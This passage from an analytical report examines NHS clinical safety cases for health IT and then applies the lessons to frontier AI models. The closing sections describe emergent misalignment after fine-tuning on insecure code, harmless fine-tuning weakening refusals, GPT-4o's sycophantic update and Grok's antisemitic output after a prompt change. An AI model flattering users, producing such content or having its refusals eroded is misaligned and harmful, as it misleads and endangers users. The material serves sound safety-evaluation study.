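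The post otherwise has little protection. Oskrochi and colleagues say that CSOs often have to challenge senior decision makers at sensitive times, such as during procurement, and must stay independent, as data protection officers do. UK data protection law forbids an organisation to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job, but the DCB standards have no such rule for CSOs. In *My submission to the national review of clinical risk management standards*, Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the charity Patient Safety Learning, argues that CSOs have never had the time, authority and protection they need.

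Some organisations hire a CSO from outside. Safehand's *What is a Clinical Safety Officer?* advertises an "Independent Clinical Safety Officer" and says the firm represents more than 160 manufacturers and healthcare organisations. An outside CSO isn't hoping for promotion and has probably seen the same mistakes elsewhere. But the client still pays the firm and can switch to another. A consultancy with that many clients could also act for both a manufacturer and a hospital that buys its product.

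### Why there are two CSOs

The hospital has its own CSO, mainly because the two CSOs know different things. The manufacturer's CSO can find out whether the new search box misleads doctors in general, while the hospital's CSO can find out which specialists cover which wards at night and whether a pharmacist would catch the mistake before morning. The manufacturer does not pay the hospital's CSO, which also gives some protection against a manufacturer's CSO who signs too easily.

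In practice the two jobs overlap. Whitton (2025), who writes for 8fold Governance, a consultancy that supplies CSOs, reports in *Version 2 of DCB0129 and DCB0160* that CSOs interpret the role very differently. Some spend a lot of effort on low-risk products and give high-risk ones only a cursory check. Others act like auditors, trying to review the manufacturer's entire technical file. Whitton thinks this may be appropriate for the manufacturer's CSO, but a hospital's CSO should concentrate on how the hospital will use the product.

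The overlap leads to arguments over which documents manufacturers must share. Shahidipour explains that the manufacturer's duty to share its report gives a hospital more than it can demand under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. That standard lets manufacturers keep their files private as long as they disclose the residual risks. But Whitton says that hospital CSOs often ask for much more than the report, including commercially sensitive material. Manufacturers worry about their intellectual property, and Whitton says neither side is sure what the contract entitles them to.

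How much information the hospital needs from the manufacturer depends on the change. For the search box, the hospital's CSO needs to know that the order of the list depends on each doctor's history, and how the company tested it. The source code would be of little use. But if the company had released version 4.3 after the first test and reported only that 12 doctors had made no errors in 240 orders, the hospital could not have discovered that the test accounts were empty. So a CSO who asks to see how the manufacturer ran a test is not necessarily re-auditing the product.

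NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to provide the risk management plan and the hazard log as well as the report. The log must allow "easy tracking of updates", with version control or timestamps. A hospital's CSO could compare the logs from two releases to see quickly what had changed. Whitton wants contracts to specify which documents the manufacturer must provide, when, and with what protection. For software that changes often, the contract would need to require them with each relevant release, not just at purchase.

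### Training and time

NHS England says a CSO must be a senior clinician with "sufficient training in clinical safety and clinical risk management". Oskrochi and colleagues say this training typically takes 9 to 12 hours, much of it in self-guided online modules. They base this figure on their own experience, and some of them have a commercial interest in the subject. Oskrochi is a paid CSO, and co-author Keith Grimes owns a consultancy that sells clinical safety services.

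Safehand says that a surgeon who acts as a CSO should be as confident about writing a safety case as about repairing a hernia. Twelve hours of training is far less than a surgeon needs to learn hernia repair, though the CSO course only has to add risk management to years of clinical experience. But clinical experience alone would not have exposed the problem with the empty test accounts. Oskrochi and colleagues say that effective CSOs also understand the technology well and have the confidence to challenge people. Some employers ask for more than the initial course, such as Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, which requires refresher training at least every two years.

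CSOs themselves complain more about their working conditions. Digital Health Networks, a professional network for people who work in health IT, set up a CSO Council in August 2024 (Digital Health, 2024), and the council surveyed CSOs that year. According to Digital Health Networks' *Digital clinical safety in the UK* (2025), respondents said that colleagues did not understand the safety process or why the CSO's role mattered, that there was too little capacity for the work, and that senior leaders did not support it. Lack of money and pressure to finish quickly made these problems worse and could turn compliance into a "tick-box" exercise.

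The published summary gives no sample size or percentages, so it shows what worries CSOs but not how many share each worry. Dissatisfied CSOs may also have been more likely to answer the survey. Still, participants in NHS England's focus groups similarly said that CSOs' skills and support varied between organisations.

Some of the CSO's work doesn't need a clinician. At Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust, the CSO checks that a project has funding, books the workshop venue, prepares the slides and arranges travel for the patients who attend. NHS Scotland's *Roles & Responsibilities* (2024) instead assigns a lead CSO and a lead clinical safety engineer to each safety case, with a project manager to oversee delivery. An engineer would also be more likely to ask what was in the test accounts.

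### A tiered profession, and its cost

Oskrochi and colleagues want to make the CSO role a profession, with better training and assessment, and to let only CSOs with enough experience assess the more complex products. Whitton also wants defined qualifications, and would have a named executive oversee the process and sign the main documents alongside the CSO. In the dispute over version 4.3, that executive would have to sign a report that the CSO had refused to sign, or release the product without one, and either choice would leave a clear record of who took the risk.

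Whitton also wants the requirements to vary with risk, and suggests borrowing from IEC 62304, a standard that classifies medical device software by how badly it could hurt someone. NHS England reports that its focus groups widely supported a tiered approach. In its 2026 consultation, NHS England asked whether the standards should require a CSO at all. It also asked whether to define a supporting role, whether to set minimum qualifications, such as a formal one in risk management, and whether CSOs need protected time.

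The main objection to stricter qualifications is that there are already too few CSOs, and the shortage would get worse, at least for a few years. NHS England says that organisations have trained and deployed thousands of them, but 8fold Governance's *Expert insights clinical safety in demand by regulators providers* describes a lack of suitably experienced ones, who have to choose which systems to assess first. Both can be true if many of the thousands do the job for a few hours a week alongside their clinical work.

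NHS England's consultation raised the idea of increasing the supply of CSOs by letting experienced people without a professional registration take the role, either with extra training or under a registered professional's supervision. Some of them, such as safety engineers, might be better at the work than the average clinician. But an unregistered CSO has no registration to lose, so management would lose one of its few reasons to take a refusal to sign seriously. Supervision would preserve that reason only if the registered supervisor also had to sign.

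The other objection is the burden on manufacturers. Whitton says that most manufacturers, particularly global ones, lack the capacity for UK-specific procedures, and that some may give the UK a lower priority if compliance becomes too heavy or unpredictable. Patients would then wait longer for useful products. Whitton's firm earns money by helping manufacturers comply, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the case for lighter rules, although its clients do have one.

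Tiering would help with both objections, because it would free experienced CSOs from products that can do little harm. However, an update can make a product more dangerous. A dictation tool that only writes down what a doctor says might start in the lowest tier, with a newly trained CSO. If an update lets it suggest diagnoses, that CSO has to notice that it now belongs in a higher tier.

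## Do hospitals have the safety cases the standards require?

Hospitals mostly lack the safety cases the standards require. Every health IT system in an NHS hospital should have two clinical safety case reports, one from the manufacturer and one from the hospital. No national body checks whether these reports exist, so in 2025 Oskrochi and colleagues asked the hospitals and other NHS organisations. The organisations held both reports for about one system in six and neither for about seven in ten.

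### The national count

The researchers sent freedom of information requests, which public bodies must answer by law, to 239 NHS organisations in England. These were 187 trusts that run hospitals, mental health services or community services, 10 ambulance trusts, and 42 integrated care boards, which plan and pay for local services. The researchers asked each organisation how many digital health technologies it used, and how many of those technologies had both reports, only the manufacturer's, or only the organisation's own.

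By June 2025, 204 organisations had replied, and 178 of them had given their total number of deployments, which added up to 14,747. A product that 50 hospitals use counts as 50 deployments, because each hospital has to write its own safety case for it. Many organisations knew how many systems they had but could not answer every question about the reports, so each percentage in the results has a different denominator.

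| Reports held | Deployments | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% for the same reason. The researchers' most quoted finding, that more than 10,000 technologies lack documented assurance, is an extrapolation. They counted 5,982 and assumed the same proportion among the 6,000 or so deployments without complete answers. The estimate may be too low, since an organisation that cannot say whether it has a safety case is unlikely to be better than average at writing them.

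The paper gives three averages for the share of systems with both reports. The median organisation had both for 25.6% of its systems, the mean across organisations was 34.7%, and the share for all deployments pooled together was 17.3%. To see how all three can be right, suppose one organisation has both reports for 2 of its 4 systems, a second for 5 of 20, and a third for 60 of 400. Their shares are 50%, 25% and 15%, so the median is 25% and the mean is 30%. The pooled share is only 16% (67 of 424), because the third organisation has most of the systems and the lowest share.

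The real figures have the same pattern, with organisations that had more systems tending to have reports for a smaller proportion of them. Their CSOs may have too much to do, but the pattern may also reflect how trusts count their systems. Trusts reported anything from 3 systems to 1,115, and hospitals do not differ that much in what they run. A trust will find many systems without a report if it lists every minor application, but may find none if it lists only its main patient record system.

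This also makes it hard to interpret the results from the 13 organisations that reported full compliance. Eight were integrated care boards, which typically use about three systems each, and five were trusts. The largest had 50 systems, and the researchers conclude that full compliance is achievable for an organisation with many systems. That is probably true for 50 systems, but it is little evidence that a trust with several hundred could comply. By contrast, 16 organisations had no safety case for any of their systems.

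The way the researchers counted systems also makes some organisations look better than they are. When an organisation could not give its total number of systems, the researchers used the number with reports as the total, which leaves out every system without a report.

### How many are up to date?

Nobody has measured whether hospitals keep these reports up to date. Oskrochi and colleagues counted a system as fully assured if both reports existed, so a report written for a 2019 version and never reopened counted the same as one revised the week before. They also did not judge the reports' quality, though they say they know of safety cases that were barely adapted templates, were copied from another hospital, or were not updated after the system changed.

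Therefore, if the organisations answered accurately, at most 17.3% of deployments had two current reports, and at most about 22% had a current report from the deployer.

To find the real share, someone would have to sample systems that have reports and compare the version in each report with the version running on the wards. Some hospitals would struggle to help because they are not required to keep a version history. Some organisations told the researchers that they had no central register of their clinical systems.

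The closest thing to evidence on updates is a few written comments that organisations added to their replies. One wrote that "Legacy systems are reviewed if serious incident occurs, or they undergo development". Another started its clinical safety process only in 2022 and decided to cover new systems and upgrades but not systems already in use. A third had bought clinical systems without any documents from the supplier, in some cases because the system was older than DCB0129, and assessed them when they were due for an upgrade.

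The researchers call these answers substandard because the standards require organisations to look for risks before an incident. They also think it very likely that every system installed since 2012 has had an update that should have led to a review.

Under the policies of these three organisations, an upgrade does at least start some safety work, as a supporter of the NHS model would hope. But the assessor cannot tell whether the upgrade has changed the clinical risk, because nobody recorded what the risk was before. The assessor must either work out the hazards of the whole system, probably in the few weeks before the upgrade, or look only at the new features and hope the rest is sound.

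Hospitals may also do less than their policies state. In Safehand's *When systems change but safety gets left behind* (2026), Michelle Emmerson, a CSO, describes how safety work tends to lapse after a system goes live. Staff don't always record local configuration changes, user testing doesn't fully cover the safety controls, and the CSO gradually stops being involved in routine decisions about small changes and defects. Emmerson gives no figures, but the account is consistent with the replies.

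### What is in the reports that exist?

The best evidence on the quality of safety cases is older. *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018) drew on three one-day workshops in early 2016 with 34 people, mainly CSOs, software engineers and safety assessors. Five safety experts from NHS Digital, which was then in charge of the standards, also reviewed 20 safety case reports for systems such as electronic prescribing, maternity care and bed management.

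They found that the standards had given people a systematic process and a common language, and that clinicians were closely involved. But most of the 20 reports did not describe the system and its clinical setting in any depth. Anyone who later has to update such a case can't tell whether a change takes the system outside its scope.

Many hazards were also described unclearly. Some were technical faults, such as "network unavailability", with no explanation of what would happen to a patient. Others were vague, such as "wrong prescription". Hospitals often started from the manufacturer's hazard log and did not adapt it to their own wards. One participant described the hazards as "often lifted from other documents" by a clinician doing the work at the last minute.

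Some teams decided on the risk rating first and then chose a severity and a likelihood to match. Others rated the likelihood of the hazard instead of the likelihood of harm, which the standards require. For example, late electronic prescriptions may be fairly common but seldom hurt anyone, because the ward has a paper backup. A team that makes this mistake will overstate the risk and may spend its time on the wrong hazards.

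To control risks, teams relied most on training staff, although participants considered training a weak control. Participants were also concerned about a "lack of documentation, traceability and assessment of changes in risk controls". If the doctors in the methotrexate example stopped confirming each other's weekend orders without telling anyone, the hazard log would still list the hazard as closed. Habli and colleagues found that staff often invent workarounds like this, sometimes for good reasons, and that hospitals rarely record or assess them. They warn that if nobody keeps updating the reports, "paper safety" may replace real safety.

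The paper gives no counts, so we can't tell how common each flaw is. The workshops also predate the current versions of the standards. NHS Digital chose the participants for their expertise and took the reports from those it had reviewed, and two of the paper's five authors worked there. But this selection probably makes the findings more worrying. If experts chosen by the responsible body complained of copied hazard logs and last-minute work, there is little reason to expect better from a trust that has never submitted a report for review.

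### Why compliance is so low

In August 2026, Roy-Highley and colleagues published a second analysis of the freedom of information replies, *Unfit for the future?*, in BMJ Innovations. It covered 211 replies and 14,848 technologies, and the proportions with and without reports had hardly changed. It also added staffing data. According to a summary by the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, 163 organisations said how many hours their CSOs worked. Trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time CSOs on average, and integrated care boards had 0.4. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps Threaten NHS Transformation* reports a median of one for all organisations.

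The average trust in the first study had 107 systems. By a rough calculation, 1.3 full-time CSOs working 220 days a year would have fewer than three days a year for each system, to cover new installations, incidents and every update. For a product with monthly releases, that is less than two hours per release. The true figure is probably lower, because the comments suggested that CSOs usually do the job alongside other duties. In 11 organisations, it was part of the work of a senior leader such as the chief nurse, and 22 couldn't say how much time they spent on the standards.

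The researchers identify four causes of non-compliance in the comments: poor understanding of the standards, immature governance, ineffective assurance processes, and treating the CSO's role as an extra duty for someone with another job. They argue that each makes the others worse. For example, an organisation that is unsure which technologies need a safety case is less likely to keep a list of them, and without a list nobody notices when a purchase goes through unassessed. Some organisations tried to refuse the request under legal exemptions for crime prevention or health and safety, which suggests they did not know what clinical safety meant.

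All this rests on short written comments, and the researchers could not ask follow-up questions. The four causes are plausible, but the comments can't show how much each one matters, or whether hiring more CSOs would fix the problem. Pavard (2026), in *Cutting Through the Noise on DCB0129/0160 Compliance*, points out that there is no published evidence that more CSOs lead to better outcomes for patients, and that each CSO is a clinician with less time for patients. Pavard's firm, 8fold Governance, supplies CSOs, so this argument runs somewhat against its interest.

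Weak enforcement is probably another cause. Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers, CSOs and other experts. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory. They consistently said the current ways of securing compliance were insufficient, and called for better tracking, clearer consequences for non-compliance, a link to regulatory inspections, and stronger requirements for monitoring systems after installation. The participants probably care more about safety standards than most people, but the manufacturers among them would bear some of the cost of tougher enforcement.

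The same document, written to accompany the 2026 consultation, says the standards have established "a mature digital clinical safety ecosystem". That claim is hard to reconcile with a national count in which seven in ten deployments had no safety case.

### Is it as bad as it sounds?

Pavard accepts that hospitals apply the standards inconsistently, but calls non-compliance "a data point, not a diagnosis". Pavard says that many organisations apply the standards to everything, whatever the risk, despite the later NHS guidance about real-time care. If so, the 70% includes harmless tools that may not need a safety case. Other organisations apply the standards too narrowly, and nobody knows which error is larger. One organisation told the researchers that only its "five core EPR systems" (electronic patient record systems) counted as health IT.

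Poor record-keeping may explain many of the missing manufacturers' reports. A manufacturer may have written a good report that the hospital never requested or didn't keep. One organisation wrote that it did not request the manufacturer's documents when buying a system, because suppliers should provide them by default, and that it did not record whether they had. Poor record-keeping can't explain the absence of the hospital's own report, which was missing for 78% of deployments, because the hospital would have had to write it.

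A better reason for caution is that the count gives every system equal weight. Suppose a trust has written excellent safety cases for prescribing, patient records, blood tests, scans and intensive care, but none for 95 minor systems. It scores 5%, though it may have dealt with most of the danger to patients. Oskrochi and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't estimate the risk because they had no data on the systems' size or complexity. We therefore can't tell whether low-scoring trusts had prioritised sensibly or not at all.

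### The dispute over old systems

The sharpest disagreement concerns systems that have run for years without a safety case, a backlog known as "legacy debt". In an October 2024 advisory statement, Digital Health Networks' CSO Council argued that for old systems that have run without problems, "the scale of clinical risk is likely lower". Its chair, Ben Jeeves, told Digital Health News that complete compliance was unlikely to be achievable in many cases (*NHS trusts warned that ‘legacy debt’ could pose patient safety risk*, 2025). He suggested that trusts give each old system a risk score and write safety cases only for those whose scores stand out. The council also recommends regular audits and recording the gaps in a risk register that senior managers review.

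Engineers call the underlying idea "proven in use". Adrian Stavert-Dobson sets out the case for it in Safehand's *SCCI 0160 assessing existing products* (2017), which uses an earlier name for DCB0160. The case is that after ten years of use, the supplier has fixed the bugs, the staff know the quirks, and a new assessment may find little that anyone can use, so a CSO with three days available would do better to spend them on something new. Pavard adds that hospitals may soon retire many of the old systems anyway.

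Oskrochi and colleagues reply that the risk is unknown. Hospital staff under-report software problems because they are busy, afraid of blame or used to working around the problems, so a lack of reported harm is poor evidence of safety. Faults may also go unnoticed for years. They say that an incompatibility between IT systems in the national breast screening programme affected 122,000 women over nine years.

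The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because an old system could well be safer than a new one in its first month and still be more dangerous than it was five years ago. Stavert-Dobson also listed the things that undermine an old system's record: functions that staff rarely use but may suddenly need, forgotten plans for recovering from a crash, changed settings, new browsers and databases underneath, and new connections to other products. Emmerson's later article for Safehand attributes the danger to unassessed changes, not to the system's age. *How yesterday’s systems are causing today’s clinical safety issues*, by Jeeves and two other CSOs, Dawson and Mullen, describes the risks of legacy systems as increasing, since suppliers stop supporting them and sometimes only one person still knows how they work.

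Ten years without known problems are good evidence about the functions staff use every day and the faults they would notice. They provide little evidence about anything else, and every update makes the evidence a bit weaker. The council's plan seems a reasonable way to use scarce time, but a trust can score its old systems only if it knows what they are and what has changed in them. Dawson and colleagues say many organisations lack even a basic inventory.

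### Do missing or stale safety cases hurt anyone?

Hospital software can harm patients. A BBC investigation in 2024 found 126 instances of serious harm linked to IT problems at 31 trusts, including three deaths, according to Digital Health News. Habli and colleagues cite an earlier review of 850 problems reported to NHS Digital between 2005 and 2011, of which 3% had harmed patients. But neither set of figures shows whether the systems at fault had safety cases, or whether anyone had kept them up to date. To find out, we have to look at how particular failures happened.

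GPs use a calculator called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and to help decide who should take drugs such as statins. A firm called ClinRisk developed it, and another firm, TPP, built it into SystmOne, its record system for GP practices. SystmOne could fill in the calculator automatically from the patient's record, where each diagnosis has a code. The two products used different versions of the coding scheme, so TPP had to match the codes in one to those in the other, and some of the matches were wrong. Some codes had also been missing from the calculator before TPP integrated it. If a diabetes code was lost in this way, for example, the calculator would treat the patient as not having diabetes and give a score that was too low.

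TPP found the error in April 2016 and fixed it that June (NHS England, 2017). Digital Health News' *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that by then the error had affected some 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices, and that the wrong scores could go back as far as 2009.

How much harm it did is unclear. The medical devices regulator, MHRA (2016), judged the overall risk low, and TPP expected that GPs would need to see only a "handful" of patients again. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that thousands could have missed out on treatment. NHS England later offered practices £6.50 for each patient affected towards the cost of reassessment, a total of about £1.7 million if practices claimed for every affected patient.

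QRISK2 shows, as Oskrochi and colleagues argue, that a fault can stay hidden for years, but it is weak evidence about missed updates. If some scores had been wrong since 2009, the fault was probably there from early on, and TPP could have revised its safety case after every later release without finding it. NHS England told GPs in a letter, quoted in Pulse, that the scores were correct if the doctor cleared the form and typed in the patient's details by hand. The missing safeguard was a test comparing automatic scores with hand-typed ones, which would probably have found the error in a day or two with a few hundred patients.

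The case counts against "proven in use". Thousands of doctors used the calculator for years, but a risk score of 9% looks as believable as one of 11%, so they could not tell from experience that the calculator was wrong.

The evidence on updates is better for clinical decision support, software that warns or advises clinicians as they work. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes four malfunctions in the United States. One involved amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. An alert reminded doctors to test the thyroid of any patient who had taken the drug for at least a year. Someone changed the drug's internal ID number in the hospital's medication dictionary but nobody changed it in the alert, so the alert stopped appearing for patients who had newly started the drug. The fault lasted from November 2009 to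 February 2013, according to ThinkReliability (2016), a firm that analyses the causes of incidents.

Wright, Ai and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, went on to collect 68 cases from 14 American sites. Several resembled the first case. When a new brand of carbamazepine came out, staff at one medical centre added it to the dictionary so that doctors could order it, but did not add it to the alert about blood tests for patients on the drug. As a result, only patients on the older brands got reminders. Defects in the record software were also common, and nearly always appeared during an upgrade. Such problems have continued. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more malfunctions, caused by errors about how a drug enters the body.

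In each of these cases, a change made an old assumption false. Such changes are easy to miss because the person who adds a brand of carbamazepine to the dictionary is doing routine pharmacy work and may not know that the alert exists. If a CSO had asked what the change did, the truthful answer would have been that doctors could now order another brand. To see the danger, someone needed to know what else relied on the dictionary. A hazard log would have helped if it had listed the alert as a control and the drug codes as something the alert depended on, instead of containing only a vague entry such as "wrong prescription".

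The American cases have limits as evidence about England. The hospitals had no duty to follow the DCB standards, so we can't tell whether a safety case would have prevented anything. The researchers found cases mainly by asking people about malfunctions they knew of, so the cases don't give a rate. The closest figure comes from a survey in the 2016 paper, in which 93% of chief medical information officers said their organisation had experienced such a malfunction and 65% reported at least one a year on average. The researchers had too little information to classify the 68 cases by their effect on patients. The most common causes were mistakes in designing or building the alert, not later changes, so many of these alerts had been wrong from the first day, much like QRISK2.

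Most of the 68 malfunctions were discovered through user reports. Users tend to report an alert that keeps appearing when it shouldn't, because it annoys them, but a doctor is much less likely to notice an alert that fails to appear. Wright and colleagues therefore obtained at least a year of daily counts for each alert from four organisations and looked for sudden jumps and drops. Some had a harmless explanation, such as the hospital turning an alert off for part of the year. Several were malfunctions that nobody at the hospital had known about.

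## Which changes to a frontier AI model undermine its safety case?

The hospital staff who added a new brand of carbamazepine did not know that an alert depended on the drug dictionary, but anyone who searched the software could have found the connection. Nobody can yet search a frontier model in that way. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and changing them for one purpose can affect behaviour that seems unrelated. Developers therefore learn what a change has done mostly by retesting the model, and they have to decide which tests to repeat.

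Whether a change undermines a safety case depends on the type of argument the case makes. An inability argument fails if the change gives the model an ability it lacked in the tests, or brings out one that the tests missed. A safeguards argument fails if the change weakens a refusal, a filter or a monitor, or gives the model a way around them. A developer may also argue that the model behaved well in tests and will therefore behave well in use. This argument fails if the change alters the model's behaviour, or if people start using the model for things the tests did not cover.

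### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

Fine-tuning a model for one job can change its other behaviour, though *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that companies usually expect everything else to stay much the same. The best-known evidence of such changes comes from Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming.

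On eight selected questions, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they went against what the developer and users would want. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned some models on secure code and others on flawed code that the user in each example had requested for a computer security class. Both kinds behaved normally. The flawed code alone therefore did not cause the change, and it seems to have mattered that the assistant was deceiving someone. This is a problem for a developer that lets customers fine-tune its model, because two customers could upload much the same code and end up with very different models.

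Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later described the effect as "broad (yet uneven)" in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, so a fine-tuned model may answer one question terribly and the next one normally. They varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task just as well without the side effects, and found no strong example of this. They also found that a model's internal activity when it read a test question, before the narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how well it would answer that question afterwards. If developers could make such predictions reliably, they could work out before a customer's training run which tests were most likely to reveal damage.

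*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* criticises the usual measure of the effect, which is the share of answers that a judge considers misaligned. Two models with the same share may misbehave in different ways. One might insult shoppers while the other helps them commit fraud, and the retailer in our invented example would need a different repair for each.

The paper proposes a benchmark called EMERGE and applies it to eight open-weight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. A result counts as emergent misalignment only if both the question and the bad content of the answer are outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and the model has not just become less competent. For example, bad medical advice from a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice does not count. The benchmark also includes models fine-tuned on matching harmless data, to separate the effect of the bad examples from the effect of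 fine-tuning itself. A developer that has to check a customer's model could use the same controls.

The 20% figure may not generalise, because the researchers selected the questions and trained the model on consistently flawed examples, whereas a company's real code has only occasional flaws. The damage can also be easy to repair. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) restored a misaligned model's good behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. But a company has to notice the misalignment before it can repair it, and one that tests its coding assistant only on code would probably not ask about unrelated subjects, such as enslaving humans, where the misalignment could show.

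### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Ordinary training data can also weaken a model's refusals, which matters because most customers will not knowingly train a model on bad examples. In an early experiment, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the small model Llama-2-7b-chat on a general set of instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests that got a fully harmful answer rose from under 1% to about 16%.

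*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) lists further examples, including one in which the same model became less safe after training on school maths problems. It also notes that OpenAI screens for explicitly harmful examples in the data customers use to fine-tune GPT-4o. Such a screen would not stop a set of maths problems, because nothing in them is obviously harmful.

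*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures the loss with an attack success rate, which is the share of a fixed set of harmful requests that the model answers unsafely, as judged by a second model. The rate is close to zero before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on data that contains nothing harmful but also no examples of refusals, the model refuses less reliably. The paper argues that one mechanism explains both why refusals are fragile and why developers can recover them.

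*RefusalGuard* (2026) gives some idea of how much performance a model loses when its safety is protected during fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning on school maths made two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, substantially less safe, though training on harmful data reduced their safety more. The paper's protective method preserved much more of their safety and kept them competitive at maths. In a harder test, the researchers trained a third model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on harmful data. It scored 63.5% on the maths problems with protection and 72.5% without it. A customer paying for better performance may not want to lose nine percentage points.

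The models in these experiments are all small, and a frontier model with more thorough safety training might lose less. But assuming so would be unwise, because Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was close to the frontier at the time.

One retest is not enough either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that safety scores varied surprisingly with changes to the fine-tuning set-up that should not have mattered, so a developer that fine-tunes and tests a model only once may pass by chance.

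Weaker refusals do not necessarily defeat a safeguards argument. The chat assistant in the example by Clymer and colleagues also had filters and account bans, which operate outside the model and still work after fine-tuning. But if the red team attacked all the safeguards together, its results do not show how much the filters can stop on their own, so the developer has to repeat the red-teaming.

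Fine-tuning can also expose a mistake in an inability argument. A model may fail a hacking test because it lacks the skill or because it refuses to try. If the developer counted refusals as failures, fine-tuning on a customer's maths problems could weaken those refusals and let the model pass without teaching it anything about hacking. The developer can avoid this mistake by testing a version of the model that does not refuse. If that version also fails, weaker refusals do not affect the inability claim.

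Fine-tuning on relevant material is different because it can add skills. A general model that could not help with a dangerous biology experiment might be able to after a pharmaceutical company has trained it on laboratory records. Buhl and colleagues measure their margin for further training by the amount of computing used, but a small amount of training on relevant material could matter more than a large amount on poetry.

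### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers retrain their own models too. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's unusually frank *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

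The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresh data. In one of them, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a source of scores for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model writes answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write answers that score well. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main scoring signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

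Each change had looked beneficial on its own. A developer that assessed each one separately, as a hasty reading of the NHS standards might suggest, could have approved them all and still released the faulty combination.

OpenAI then put the finished model through its usual checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally looked good |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like it |
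| Safety tests, mostly for direct harm by malicious users | No concern about sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The experts had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the experts' impressions, even though the measurements looked good. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call".

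The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives the model before every conversation, and this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

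If OpenAI had written a safety case for GPT-4o before this update, an inability argument would probably have survived, since nothing in the account suggests that the model became more capable of causing a catastrophe. A safeguards argument about malicious users might have survived too. But the claim that the model behaved well failed, and nobody had a test for the part of its behavior that went wrong, so repeating every test from the old safety case would not have helped.

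The update also exposed a change that came from users rather than from OpenAI. OpenAI says people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. Flattery that is only a nuisance in an answer about a holiday plan could be dangerous in an answer to someone who wants to stop taking their medication. The deployment context had changed gradually, much as a hospital's pilot can grow ward by ward.

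OpenAI said afterwards that it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. It also concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It had expected this update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it in advance or explain the changes properly in its release notes. A hospital using GPT-4o through ChatGPT would have had no good way of knowing that it needed to reopen its own safety case.

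### Changing only the instructions

A developer can also change a model's behaviour without training it, by editing the system prompt. On 7 July 2025, xAI updated software used by Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. The next day Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the update had accidentally restored some old instructions. These included instructions not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, so its replies to extremist posts were also extremist. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

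xAI ran experiments on the prompt and identified the lines responsible. It blamed the system prompt, not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The outlet was sceptical, noting that Grok 4 had also been searching for Elon Musk's own posts on contentious subjects, which xAI said it would correct in the model itself. Musk had also announced an update to Grok a few days before the incident. The prompt may not explain everything about Grok's behaviour that month, but a few sentences in it evidently caused most of the harmful output on 8 July.

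Those sentences could not have given the model new knowledge, so an inability argument would generally have held, but a claim that the model behaves well or refuses to write hate speech would have failed. The old instructions came in through an ordinary software update, which perhaps nobody regarded as a change to the model. A company that requires a safety review whenever someone edits the prompt could miss a change like this.

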